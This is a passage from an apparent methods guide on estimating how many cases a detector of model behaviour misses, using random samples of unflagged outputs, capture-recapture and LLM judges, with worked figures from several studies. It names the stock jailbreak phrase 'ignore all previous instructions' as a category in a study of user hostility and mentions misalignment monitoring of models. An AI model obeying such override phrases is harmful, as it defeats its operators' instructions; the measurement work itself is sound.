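Precision needs rechecking because a term can pass by luck. If six of a term's ten new matches are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for its precision runs from 0.31 to 0.83. Terms chosen for doing well in the first half will, on average, do somewhat worse in the second.

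Even a term worth adding can lower the detector's overall precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 600 real cases, the detector flags 200 outputs and 180 of the flags are right. A new term adds 50 flags, of which 30 are right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Prevalence | 6.0% | 6.0% |

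The flagged rate rises by a quarter even though the model has not changed, so rates from the old and new lexicons are not comparable. Anyone who changes the lexicon has to run the new version on every model in the comparison.

F1 is too lenient as a rule for accepting terms. Adding a term raises F1 whenever the share of its new flags that are correct exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is 0.225 in this example, so the rule would accept a term even if three out of four of its new flags were wrong. Requiring a fixed minimum share of correct new flags, such as 60%, is stricter and easier to explain, though the right minimum depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

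It takes a fair number of real cases to tell when recall has stopped rising. If the second half contains 30, catching one more raises recall by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be luck. Checking the second half after every round also gradually turns it into part of the tuning data, so it is better to take the final figure from a third group of outputs that is set aside and used only once.

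A plateau means that the search has run out of terms that meet the rule, but the lexicon can still be far from complete, as *FACTWASH*'s attribution list was. The ten-match minimum is one likely reason. A hundred phrasings that occur three times each would account for 300 missed cases, and none would meet the minimum.

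## Estimating the missed fraction from unflagged outputs

Even an extended lexicon leaves some cases unflagged, and the only way to find out how many is to read outputs that the detector did not mark. Reading a random sample of them is enough to estimate the number of missed cases, which can be combined with the number of confirmed flags to estimate recall.

### A random sample of the pool

In the running example, the detector flagged 200 of 10,000 outputs and 180 of the flags were right. The other 9,800 outputs are the unflagged pool. The calculation has four steps:

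1. Draw a random sample from the pool and label it by the same rule as the flagged outputs.
2. Divide the number of real cases in the sample by the sample size. This is the estimated elusion rate.
3. Multiply the elusion rate by the size of the pool to estimate the number of missed cases.
4. Divide the true positives by the true positives plus the missed cases.

In one line, with U for the size of the unflagged pool and e for the elusion rate,

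**recall = TP / (TP + U × e).**

Suppose a labeller reads 300 of the 9,800 outputs and finds three real cases. The elusion rate is 1%, which implies about 98 missed cases. Recall is then 180 / 278, or 0.65, and the missed fraction is 0.35.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson formula puts the lower limit of the elusion rate at 0.34%, but at that rate a sample of 300 would contain three or more real cases about 8% of the time, so the limit is too high. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is safer with such small counts. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more cases would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. The exact interval here runs from 0.21% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 284 missed cases, which puts recall between 0.39 and 0.90.

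Uncertainty about precision matters much less. If the labeller had read only 100 of the 200 flags and found 90 real cases, the number of true positives could be from 165 to 189. With 98 missed cases, recall would range only from 0.63 to 0.66. After reading a hundred or so flags, a labeller would do better to read more of the unflagged pool than more flags.

Labelling mistakes distort a recall estimate more than a precision estimate. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks one in 200 of the outputs that lack the behaviour. Among 300 unflagged outputs, that adds 1.5 false misses on average. If half of the three apparent misses are mistakes, the recall is 0.79 instead of 0.65. A second person should re-read every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

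The opposite mistake, overlooking a real case, is harder to catch. After two hundred outputs without the behaviour, most people start to skim. One remedy is to mix confirmed cases into the sample without telling the labeller which they are. If the labeller catches only 24 of 30 planted cases, the measured elusion rate is probably too low by about a fifth.

This kind of sampling can also run continuously. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's models that takes a random 5% of the traffic its first screen doesn't flag and reviews it further.

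### How much reading a rare behaviour takes

The relative standard error of the estimated number of missed cases is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found in the sample. It is about 32% with ten missed cases and 10% with a hundred. At an elusion rate of 1%, finding ten means reading about 1,000 unflagged outputs. If recall is 0.90, the pool contains only 20 missed cases, so finding ten would mean reading about half the pool.

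A more modest aim is to show that recall is above some level R. If a sample of n outputs contains no real cases, the rule of three limits the elusion rate to about 3/n. Putting that into the formula for recall and solving for n gives

n ≥ 3R / ((1 − R) × t),

where t is the number of true positives divided by the size of the unflagged pool. The table shows how many outputs someone would have to read, without finding a single missed case, to show that recall is at least R.

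| True positives as a share of the unflagged pool | R = 0.50 | R = 0.75 | R = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |

The running example is close to the first row. The size of the pool matters only through t, so a pool ten times as large with ten times as many true positives needs the same sample size. The amount of reading becomes impractical when true positives are rare. With two true positives for every 10,000 unflagged outputs, establishing a recall of even one half requires reading 15,000 unflagged outputs.

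These sample sizes are also minimums, because they assume that the sample contains no misses. If the recall in the running example is exactly 0.90, a sample large enough to show recall of at least 0.90 would contain three missed cases on average, and would have none only about one time in 25. A sample with no misses becomes likely only when the recall is well above the level being tested. Finding even one miss raises the required sample size by nearly 60%.

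### After a rate of zero

If the detector flagged nothing, every output is unflagged, so the elusion rate equals the prevalence. We can then estimate prevalence from the sample without estimating recall.

Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 outputs, and a labeller reads 200 of them at random and finds four real cases. The estimated prevalence is 2%, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 5.0%. Recall on these 1,000 outputs is zero, because at least four of them show the behaviour and the detector flagged none. The four cases also show how this model words the behaviour.

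If the labeller finds no cases in 200 outputs, the upper limit on prevalence is about 1.5%. A detector that flags none of the full 1,000 outputs gives a tighter upper limit only if its recall is above 0.2. Reading 200 outputs is therefore often more informative than running an untested word list on all 1,000.

### Reading a wider net first

Most outputs in a random sample give no reason for suspicion. Stratified sampling, which divides the pool into parts and treats each differently, makes better use of reading time. The researcher runs a much looser detector on the unflagged pool, reads everything it catches, and then reads a random sample of the rest. For refusals, this detector might catch any output that contains "sorry", "unable", "instead" or "consult", along with every unusually short output. It could also be an LLM judge told to flag anything doubtful.

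Suppose the net catches 400 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs, and 60 of them are real cases. The labeller then reads 300 of the other 9,400 and finds no real cases.

The 60 cases are a count, so labelling mistakes are the only source of uncertainty about them. They limit recall to at most 180 / 240, or 0.75. The sample of 300 gives a lower bound. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the remaining 9,400 outputs, or 94, are real cases, so recall is at least 180 / 334, or 0.54. The more cautious two-sided limit used for the first sample would lower this bound to 0.51.

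This took 700 readings. If the researcher had instead read 700 outputs chosen purely at random and found seven real cases, the interval would have run from 0.47 to 0.82. The net helps moderately in this example, and would help more if it caught a larger share of the missed cases. Its own precision hardly matters. Only 15% of the candidates were real here, which would be very poor for a detector but is very good for choosing what to read, since only about 1% of randomly drawn outputs are real cases. If the net is no better than chance, the researcher has wasted some reading but still has a valid sample of the rest.

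A miss in the sample of the rest would count for much more than one in the net. Each of the 300 outputs stands for 31 others, so a single real case among them would raise the estimate of missed cases from 60 to about 91. The general formula adds up the parts:

missed cases = U₁e₁ + U₂e₂ + … + Uₖeₖ,

where each part of the pool has its own size and its own elusion rate. If the net catches too much to read in full, the labeller can sample that part too, and the formula still applies.

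### Legal documents, and a recall of at most 20%

The best-known early use of this approach comes from legal document search. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them, on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) collected for the defence of a corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into word searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

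Over 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four out of five of those were relevant, so they had no sign of a problem. They had worked on the case from the beginning, but knowing the material well did not help them notice what was missing.

To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. They instead drew random samples from subsets of the unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones. The lawyers labelled the samples without knowing that the searches had missed these documents. When they were given some sets a second time, their labels were almost identical.

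Blair and Maron's study looked for missed documents only in subsets rich in relevant ones. It did not estimate how many relevant documents lay outside those subsets, so its average recall of 20% is a maximum. Blair and Maron say they may not have found even half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, the average recall would be about 11%.

Their examples show why searching with chosen terms doesn't reveal when to stop. The word "accident" was central to one request, but some documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. A search for "trap correction" led to other names for the same thing, first "wire warp", then "shunt correction system", then "Roman circle method", then "air truck". That search took more than 40 hours and ended only because time ran out. A random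 sample of the remaining documents could have indicated whether more searching was worthwhile.

The missed documents also differed from the ones the searches found. Critics of the company's conduct tended to write "accident", while people who had been involved, and might be to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" would have returned a one-sided account. The same could happen with model outputs if, say, blunt refusals use stock phrases and evasive ones do not. The flagged cases would then be a poor guide to what the missed ones look like.

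The whole test took two researchers and six support staff six months, and cost almost half a million dollars. Most of that effort went into running real searches and looking for alternative wording. Checking a sample of 300 short model outputs takes far less work.

### Eight missed mentions in 8,464 explanations

A broad search can cover nearly the whole pool of outputs when they are short, as in the search for missed mentions in *What Would Falsify It?*. That paper used a cue before each multiple-choice question, a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. With the cue, the three main models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the detector found very few explanations that mentioned the expert's opinion.

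The first of the three searches used the list of 44 terms. The second looked for explanations that credited someone else with the answer without using the nouns in the detector's patterns. The third checked everything left over for any reference to a person or to an act of saying something.

The models could write at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and in 7 of the 8 mentions the nets recovered, this limit cut the text off just before the noun the detector was searching for. Unfamiliar wording therefore accounts for at most one of these misses.

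Each model wrote 2,116 explanations, so the corrected rates of 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% for the three main models correspond to 37, 9 and 136 mentions, or 182 in total. With 8 misses across all four models, the detector's recall was at least 0.96, measured against every mention the author found. If recall had been 0.5, the nets would have found about as many missed mentions as the detector caught. This is good evidence that the mentions are rare and that the low count does not come from a gap in the lexicon.

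An explanation could still refer to the expert's opinion without being caught by any of the detectors, though that is hard to do in 48 tokens. A random sample of the unflagged explanations would have given an estimate of how often this happened. To put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate, or about 8 explanations in the whole set, someone would have had to read 3,000 explanations, about as much text as a long novel, and find no such references.

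The 48-token cap on explanations is a more serious limitation. A model that would have mentioned the expert in its third sentence counts as not mentioning the expert. The near-absence of mentions therefore applies only to the first 48 tokens of an explanation. Regenerating a few hundred explanations with a higher cap would show whether it continues beyond that point.

### Hostility towards chatbots in 1.5 million turns

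At the other extreme, Zeng and colleagues used a very small sample from a very large pool. They measured how often users mistreat chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from a website where people compare models. These conversations contain 1,498,473 user messages.

At least one of two detectors flagged 4.96% of turns. The first was a lexicon with eight categories of hostility or pressure aimed at the model. The second was a set of labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, supplied with the data, which mark harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifier detects toxic messages but cannot distinguish attacks on the assistant from requests to write something offensive.

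An LLM judge then labelled a sample of flags from each category of the lexicon. "Jailbreak coercion" means trying to get the model to break its rules, for instance by telling it to ignore all previous instructions.

| Category | Turns flagged | Flags labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.79% | 78 | 11.5% |
| Demanding speech | 0.45% | 79 | 16.5% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 78 | 73.1% |
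| Jailbreak coercion | 0.43% | 74 | 82.4% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 70 | 30.0% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 73 | 49.3% |
| Identity hate | 0.010% | 76 | 1.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | 0.002% | 23 | 39.1% |

Profanity is the most common flag by a wide margin, but most of those flags are wrong. After correction for precision, jailbreak coercion and sexual coercion are the most common categories. Demanding speech scored badly partly because its patterns include "yes or no", which people often write when they want a text classified. One author relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's labels and mostly agreed with them, but profanity was the only lexicon category in that check.

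The lexicon's precision is 39.5%, weighted by the number of flags in each category. To estimate mistreatment aimed at the assistant, Zeng and colleagues combined the lexicon with only the classifier's harassment and hate labels, which together flagged 3.00% of turns. They applied a precision of 39.5% to turns that only the lexicon flagged, 35.0% to turns that both flagged, and 8.1% to turns that only the classifier flagged. This gives an estimate of about 13,500 real cases, or 0.90% of turns.

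This corrects for false alarms but not for misses. As a first check on misses, one author read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, an elusion rate of 13.8% (Wilson interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

Zeng and colleagues do not extrapolate the 13.8% rate to all unflagged turns. There are about 1,424,000 of these, so the rate implies 196,000 missed cases, with a range from 78,000 to 436,000. Adding these to the 13,500 detected cases would raise the prevalence from 0.90% to about 14%, and recall would be 0.06. Even if all 74,000 flagged turns were real cases, recall would be only 0.27.

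Using the classifier alone to find cases the lexicon missed gives a very different impression. The turns that only the classifier flagged add about 1,070 cases to the lexicon's 12,400, so the lexicon's recall is at most 0.92. A researcher who mistook that upper bound for an estimate would conclude that the lexicon misses very little.

However, neither 14% nor 0.06 is usable, because the 29 turns were not a random sample of the pool. The reader labelled the first 29 of 300 sampled unflagged turns, in file order. All 29 came from just three blocks of the dataset's first file. Neighbouring turns can resemble one another, and three of the four misses were templates, ready-made prompts that people copy from each other. Among the flagged turns, 37.4% repeated an earlier flagged turn word for word.

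Correcting for grouped outputs widens the interval for the elusion rate. If the 29 turns form three groups of about ten, and we assume a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they carry as much information as eight independent turns. The interval then runs from about 3% to 48%. This correction doesn't account for the possibility that the first file differs from the others.

The four misses may not belong in the same total as the 0.90%. Three pressed the model for content or role-play, and the fourth was coercion into explicit role-play. None was an insult or a threat. They count as mistreatment under the study's rules for the lexicon, but someone interested only in attacks on the assistant would exclude them and have zero misses in 29.

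The sample makes high recall hard to believe, at least for the broad definition. If every flag was right and recall was 0.90, the unflagged turns would contain about 8,300 missed cases, or one in 172, and a random sample of 29 would include four or more about once in 40,000 tries. Even if the sample counts as only eight independent turns with one miss, the chance of finding at least one is about 5%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that recall is "materially incomplete", which is about as much as 29 turns can support.

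A better estimate would have taken little extra work. If the 300 turns had been shuffled before reading, the first 29 would have been a random sample of them. Labelling all 300 and finding the same share of misses would have narrowed the interval to between 10% and 18%, provided the 300 were a random draw from the pool. Shuffling is useful in any such check because people often stop before the end of the list.

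### Ratings of coverage

Some studies ask people to rate how complete the detections are, without counting misses. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. The model extracted 29,896 episodes from 20,574 sessions and kept 16,118 of them after a second pass. Two annotators reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

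Two annotators read 30 whole sessions and rated the coverage of each as 0 (valid episodes missed), 1 (partially complete) or 2 (all valid episodes captured). The mean was 1.77, with an interval from 1.57 to 1.93. Reading whole sessions is sound because annotators can find episodes that the model never extracted. But dividing 1.77 by 2 does not give a recall of 0.88, because the ratings don't count how many episodes were captured or missed.

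The same mean rating can correspond to very different recall, because a session is rated "partially complete" whether the model missed one episode or half of them. Suppose 23 sessions score 2 (complete) and contain one episode each, while seven score 1 (partially complete) and contain ten each. The mean rating is 1.77. If the model found nine of the ten episodes in each partial session, recall is 86 out of 93, or 0.92. If it found five, recall is 58 out of 93, or 0.62.

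Tang and colleagues take the rating as a sign that their method captures most of the episodes, and they may well be right. If the annotators had recorded how many episodes each session contained and how many the model found, they could have roughly estimated recall from the same reading. At the study's average of 0.78 episodes per session, 30 sessions would contain about 24 episodes. If the model had found 21 of them, recall would be 0.88, with a Wilson interval from 0.69 to 0.96.

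## Estimating the missed fraction with a second detector

When real cases are very rare, a labeller may have to read tens of thousands of randomly chosen unflagged outputs to learn much about recall. A second detector, built differently from the first, gives the labeller a much shorter list to read. The fraction of real cases on that list that the first detector missed is a rough estimate of the fraction it misses overall.

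### Relative recall

Relative recall is the share of the real cases flagged by the second detector that the first detector also flags. In the running example, the first detector flagged 180 real cases among 10,000 outputs. Suppose a second detector flags 240 real cases, including 150 of those 180. The first detector's relative recall is 150 / 240, or 0.625.

Medical librarians use a version of this to test search filters, which are lists of terms for finding a particular kind of study. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) tested three filters for finding randomised trials in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. They checked the filters against 1,456 trials that review teams had already found for 105 published reviews, mostly by searching several databases and following up references. The usual test requires someone to search whole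 journals by hand. The filters retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of the 1,456 trials.

Those figures are probably somewhat high, because every review had used a version of the main filter in its own search, so the filter had helped to assemble the trials used to test it. In the running example, the same mistake would mean adding the first detector's own finds to the denominator, which gives 180 / 270, or 0.67. That ratio is still useful as an upper limit on the first detector's recall, because at least 270 real cases exist.

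Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can be high when actual recall is close to zero. This can happen if both detectors search for the same few phrases, because they then find nearly all the same cases and miss the rest.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again later. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two detectors. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of confirmed cases that each one flags, m the number that both flag, and N the unknown total. If the first detector's share of the second detector's cases equals its share of all cases, then m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and so

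**N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.**

The Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the number of real cases as N = n₁n₂ / m. In the example, this gives 180 × 240 / 150, or 288. The detectors found 270 between them, so they both missed an estimated 18. The first detector's estimated recall is 180 / 288, or 0.625, the same as its relative recall. The two are always equal, because the formula rearranges to n₁ / N = m / n₂. Capture-recapture also estimates the total, and it shows the assumptions needed for relative recall to equal recall.

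The formula tends to give too high a total when few cases overlap. Chapman's version corrects most of this:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

If one detector finds 180 cases and a second finds 240, with 150 in common, the Chapman estimator and the simpler Lincoln–Petersen formula both give a total of 288, to the nearest whole number. If the detectors find 5 and 6 cases, with one in common, the Chapman estimator gives 20 and the simpler formula gives 30.

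Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give the variance of Chapman's estimate as

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)).

Here the standard deviation is 5.8, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 277 to 299, which puts recall between 0.60 and 0.65. It is easy to trust such a narrow interval too much, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the formula's assumptions are wrong.

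If the first detector found no real cases, n₁ and m are both zero and the Lincoln–Petersen formula becomes 0 / 0. Chapman's version returns n₂, which amounts to assuming that the second detector missed nothing. The overlap therefore can't show how many cases both detectors missed. A second detector is still worth running after a rate of zero, because one confirmed case is enough to show that the behaviour occurs.

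### What the formula assumes

The detectors must find cases independently. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), two people look for papers for the same survey, and their searches are independent if one person finding a paper has no effect on the other's chance of finding it. A cascade, in which the second detector reads only what the first left unflagged, violates this condition. In *Lie to Me*, three LLM judges read only the reasoning texts in which search patterns had found no acknowledgement of a hint, so no text could be found by both methods and there is no overlap to count. Running the judges on the first detector's confirmed cases as well would fix this, and in the running example it would add only 180 texts.

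At least one of the two detectors must also be equally likely to catch each real case. The other detector's chance of catching a case can vary by any amount from case to case.

Both detectors must target the same behaviour, or a difference in definition will look like a miss. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, search patterns counted 74.4% of 10,276 cases as acknowledging a hint, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet, counted 69.7%. The judge counted a case only if the hint played a real part in the reasoning. The two detectors in the study of hostility towards chatbots were even further apart. Without relabelling, nobody can tell which disagreements are errors. To fix this, one person can label the flags from both detectors by one written definition, without knowing which detector produced each flag.

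n₁, n₂ and m must count only confirmed cases. Suppose nobody had checked the flags in the example, and the first detector's 200 flags included 20 false ones and the second detector's 300 included 60. If the detectors share no false flags, the formula gives 200 × 300 / 150, or 400 cases instead of 288, and a recall of 0.50 for the first detector.

Estimating recall requires counting the cases that both detectors find, because their overall rates don't show the overlap. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* that a list of refusal phrases showed similar trends to the WildGuard classifier, which is a fair reason to use the list to follow trends. But when two detectors each find 180 cases, the estimated recall is 0.72 if they share 130 of them and 0.17 if they share only 30.

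### Easy cases and hard cases

The assumption most likely to fail is that all real cases are equally easy to catch. A refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" is easy for almost any detector to catch, but one that changes the subject is hard for many. Suppose there are 200 easy cases and 200 hard ones, and each detector independently catches 80% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Real cases | First detector | Second detector | Both | Neither |
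|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 8 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 162 |
| **All** | **400** | **180** | **180** | **130** | **170** |

For the bottom row, the formula gives 180 × 180 / 130, or about 249 cases, but there are actually 400. The first detector's recall therefore appears to be 0.72 when it is 0.45. The formula also implies that both detectors missed about 19 cases, but they actually missed 170.

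The formula gives the correct total of 200 within each group (160 × 160 / 128 and 20 × 20 / 2). It therefore helps to split the outputs by something that predicts difficulty, such as the type of prompt, and estimate each part separately. But the estimate for the hard group depends on only two shared cases, and a third would lower it from 200 to 133.

If r₁ and r₂ are the two detectors' true recalls, the estimate tends towards

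**estimated recall = r₁ + c / r₂,**

where c is the covariance, across all real cases, between the two detectors' chances of catching a case. It is positive when the cases that one detector tends to catch are also the ones that the other tends to catch. In the table, c is 0.1225, and 0.45 + 0.1225 / 0.45 is 0.72. When c is zero, the estimate is right on average.

The estimate can also be too low. If the second detector caught 10% of the first detector's easy cases and 80% of its hard ones, only 32 cases would overlap, and the estimated recall would be 0.18. In practice c is more likely to be positive, because most methods easily catch stock phrases and plain statements, so it is usually safest to treat the estimate as optimistic.

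Adding a third detector improves the estimate only a little. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies Chao's estimator to several reviewers searching the same documents. In its simplest form, the estimator puts the number of cases that every reviewer missed at f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of cases that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. With a third detector like the two in the table, the estimated total would rise from 249 to about 280, still far below 400.

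### Shared blind spots

Two language models are a convenient pair of detectors, but they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

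Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among LLM judges that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. When one such frontier model was paired with a small open model, the correlation was only 0.07.

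Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of 1,000 real cases. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 10 cases. With a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, they would both miss about 60. The recall estimated from their overlap would then be 0.96 for each detector, when the true recall is 0.90. The estimated missed fraction would be 4.4%, less than half the true 10%.

Detectors with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be model errors, since noisy human labels or unstated rating conventions could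 produce the same pattern.

None of these studies paired a word list with an LLM judge, so they don't show how much the two overlap in what they miss. A word list and a judge probably miss fewer of the same cases than two judges would, because a judge does not need exact wording, but both could easily miss a refusal disguised as a helpful answer.

### An LLM judge as the second detector

An LLM judge is the obvious second detector for a set of rules. *FACTWASH* tested LLM judges on memory writes, the notes an AI system stores about a conversation. A person had labelled each note by asking whether it would mislead a later reader, and the judges received the same question.

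| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 real memory writes, 20 of them bad | Rules | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 46 adversarial examples, 26 of them bad | Rules | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The smaller judge missed 14 of the 20 bad writes in the real data. Some of its explanations said that the memory "accurately captures the core fact". It was checking whether the claim had survived the rewrite, and it did not flag that the words marking the claim as hearsay were gone. The judge did much better than the rules on examples written to avoid the rules' word lists.

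The comparison used only one prompt and two models. With 20 bad writes, the Wilson intervals for recall are 0.76 to 0.99 for the rules, 0.15 to 0.52 for Haiku and 0.30 to 0.70 for Sonnet. The rules' recall of 0.95 is also probably too high, because the author had used the same writes to set one of the tool's thresholds and the labelling was not blind. Even so, the gap between the rules and Haiku is too large to be explained by chance.

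Low recall in the second detector leaves few cases to work with, but does not by itself bias relative recall. Even if the rules had caught all six of Haiku's cases, the interval for relative recall would run from 0.61 to 1.00. The bias comes from which cases the judge catches. According to *FACTWASH*, the judge caught the loss when the source contained flagrant markers such as "rumor has it", and those cases are also the easiest for a word list to catch.

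Relative recall has much less room for bias when the judge's own recall is high. On the adversarial examples, Haiku found 24 of the 26 bad writes and the rules found 15, so both found between 13 and 15 of them. Whichever writes each detector missed, the rules' relative recall must be between 0.54 and 0.63, close to their true recall of 0.58.

Measurements of that recall range from very low to high. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a judge to find unsafe responses by agents with a memory. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) looked for code that relies on things that do not exist, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) looked for hate speech. All three found high recall against human labels. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* looked for admissions that a hint had influenced an answer, and found very low recall with two judges.

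| Study | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 0.95–1.00 | 0.50–0.69 |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | 0.92 | 0.79–0.82 |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, GPT-4o | about 0.25 | 0.80 |

The last recall is calculated from the study's other figures. GPT-4o was more accurate than gpt-oss-20b (87% against 80%) only because it raised fewer false alarms, so choosing it for its accuracy would not have improved recall.

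The 0.93 may be slightly too high. The researchers first labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined only the responses on which they and the judge disagreed, so they never rechecked any case that both had missed.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests models that review hardware designs. Ten models each rejected between 96.5% and 100% of 114 designs with bugs. But some rejections cited a problem that wasn't there, and counting only those with a sound reason lowered one model's recall from 97.4% to 90.4%. According to the study's title, these reviewers also routinely reject correct designs, so they may have rejected some of the buggy designs by luck.

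A judge's errors can also be mostly misses. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses that might violate human rights. Three of the four had more misses than false alarms with every prompt. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to twenty to one. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging a disproportionate number of the violations. Anyone who uses a judge to look for harmful outputs should count the outputs it refuses to judge and read them.

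Judges may do well on conspicuous behaviours and badly when the evidence is a missing qualifier or an indirect remark. The wording of the task probably matters too. When *FACTWASH* asked a model only whether a single sentence was hedged or attributed to someone, its recall was 0.79 for hedges and 0.60 for attributions, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 for the word lists on the same sentences. But a narrow question does not guarantee high recall. A model asked whether the source supported each sentence of a memory caught only 8 of 27 unsupported claims. The only safe course is to measure the judge's recall on the behaviour in question and to check that its verdicts reach the final count, since they failed to do so in the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied.

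### Choosing between a second detector and a random sample

A second detector is good at showing that the first detector's recall is low. Each case it finds that the first detector missed lowers the upper limit on the first detector's recall, even if the two detectors are not independent. It is much worse at showing that recall is high, because two detectors can agree closely and still miss the same cases. A second detector is most useful when it works differently from the first and the behaviour is so rare that a random sample would probably contain no missed cases.

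The second detector's false positives determine how much checking its flags require. In one of the comparisons in *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge wrongly flagged 80 of 774 cases without the behaviour. At that rate, a second detector would produce about 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 outputs, and reading 1,000 outputs chosen at random might then be more informative than reading the flagged ones.

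A random sample can serve as the second capture. Every real case has the same chance of being drawn, so the independence assumption holds by design, however uneven the first detector is. Doerfler and colleagues recommend this design for counting cases of disease, but with a better formula than Chapman's. Their formula divides the number of new cases in the sample by the sampling fraction, then adds the first source's confirmed cases. Suppose someone labels 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs at random and finds 29 real cases, of which the first detector had flagged 18. Chapman's formula gives 285 cases, with a standard deviation of 37. The better formula adds 11 / 0.1 to the first detector's 180 confirmed cases and gives 290, with a standard deviation of 31. It is more precise because it scales up only the missed cases. Both calculations assume that the labels are correct.

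The strongest approach combines a second detector with random sampling, much like the earlier method of first reading the outputs caught by a wider net. The labeller reads everything that either detector flagged, then a random sample of the outputs that neither flagged, and calculates recall as before. If both detectors ran on all the outputs, the labeller can also test for shared blind spots by comparing the number of missed cases estimated from the sample with the capture-recapture estimate.

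In the example with easy and hard cases, the formula predicts that both detectors missed about 19 cases, but the true figure is 170. Reading a random sample of the outputs that neither detector flagged would usually expose this error in a few hours. If there are roughly 9,700 such outputs, and the formula's prediction were right, a sample of 300 would contain 0.6 missed cases on average, and three or more only about 2% of the time. With 170 missed cases, the sample would contain five on average, and three or more about 90% of the time.

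*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, followed a similar plan. A second screening recovered papers that the first had wrongly excluded, leaving 591 records excluded. Nobody read any record twice during the second screening, so its recall could not be estimated from its own results. A different reader then checked 122 of the 591, covering all 41 reasons for exclusion. An estimated 4.5% of the excluded records should have been kept (interval 0.7% to 8.4%), which implies about 21 more eligible papers among the other 469. The estimated recall of the screening is therefore 98.6%, counting only papers that the original searches had returned.

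## Correcting the rate and comparing models

Multiplying a detector's flagged rate by its precision and dividing by its recall corrects the rate for the detector's errors, but only if precision was measured on the same outputs, because precision changes with the prevalence of the behaviour. Recall and specificity do not depend directly on prevalence, so a correction based on them can sometimes use labels from other outputs.

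### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

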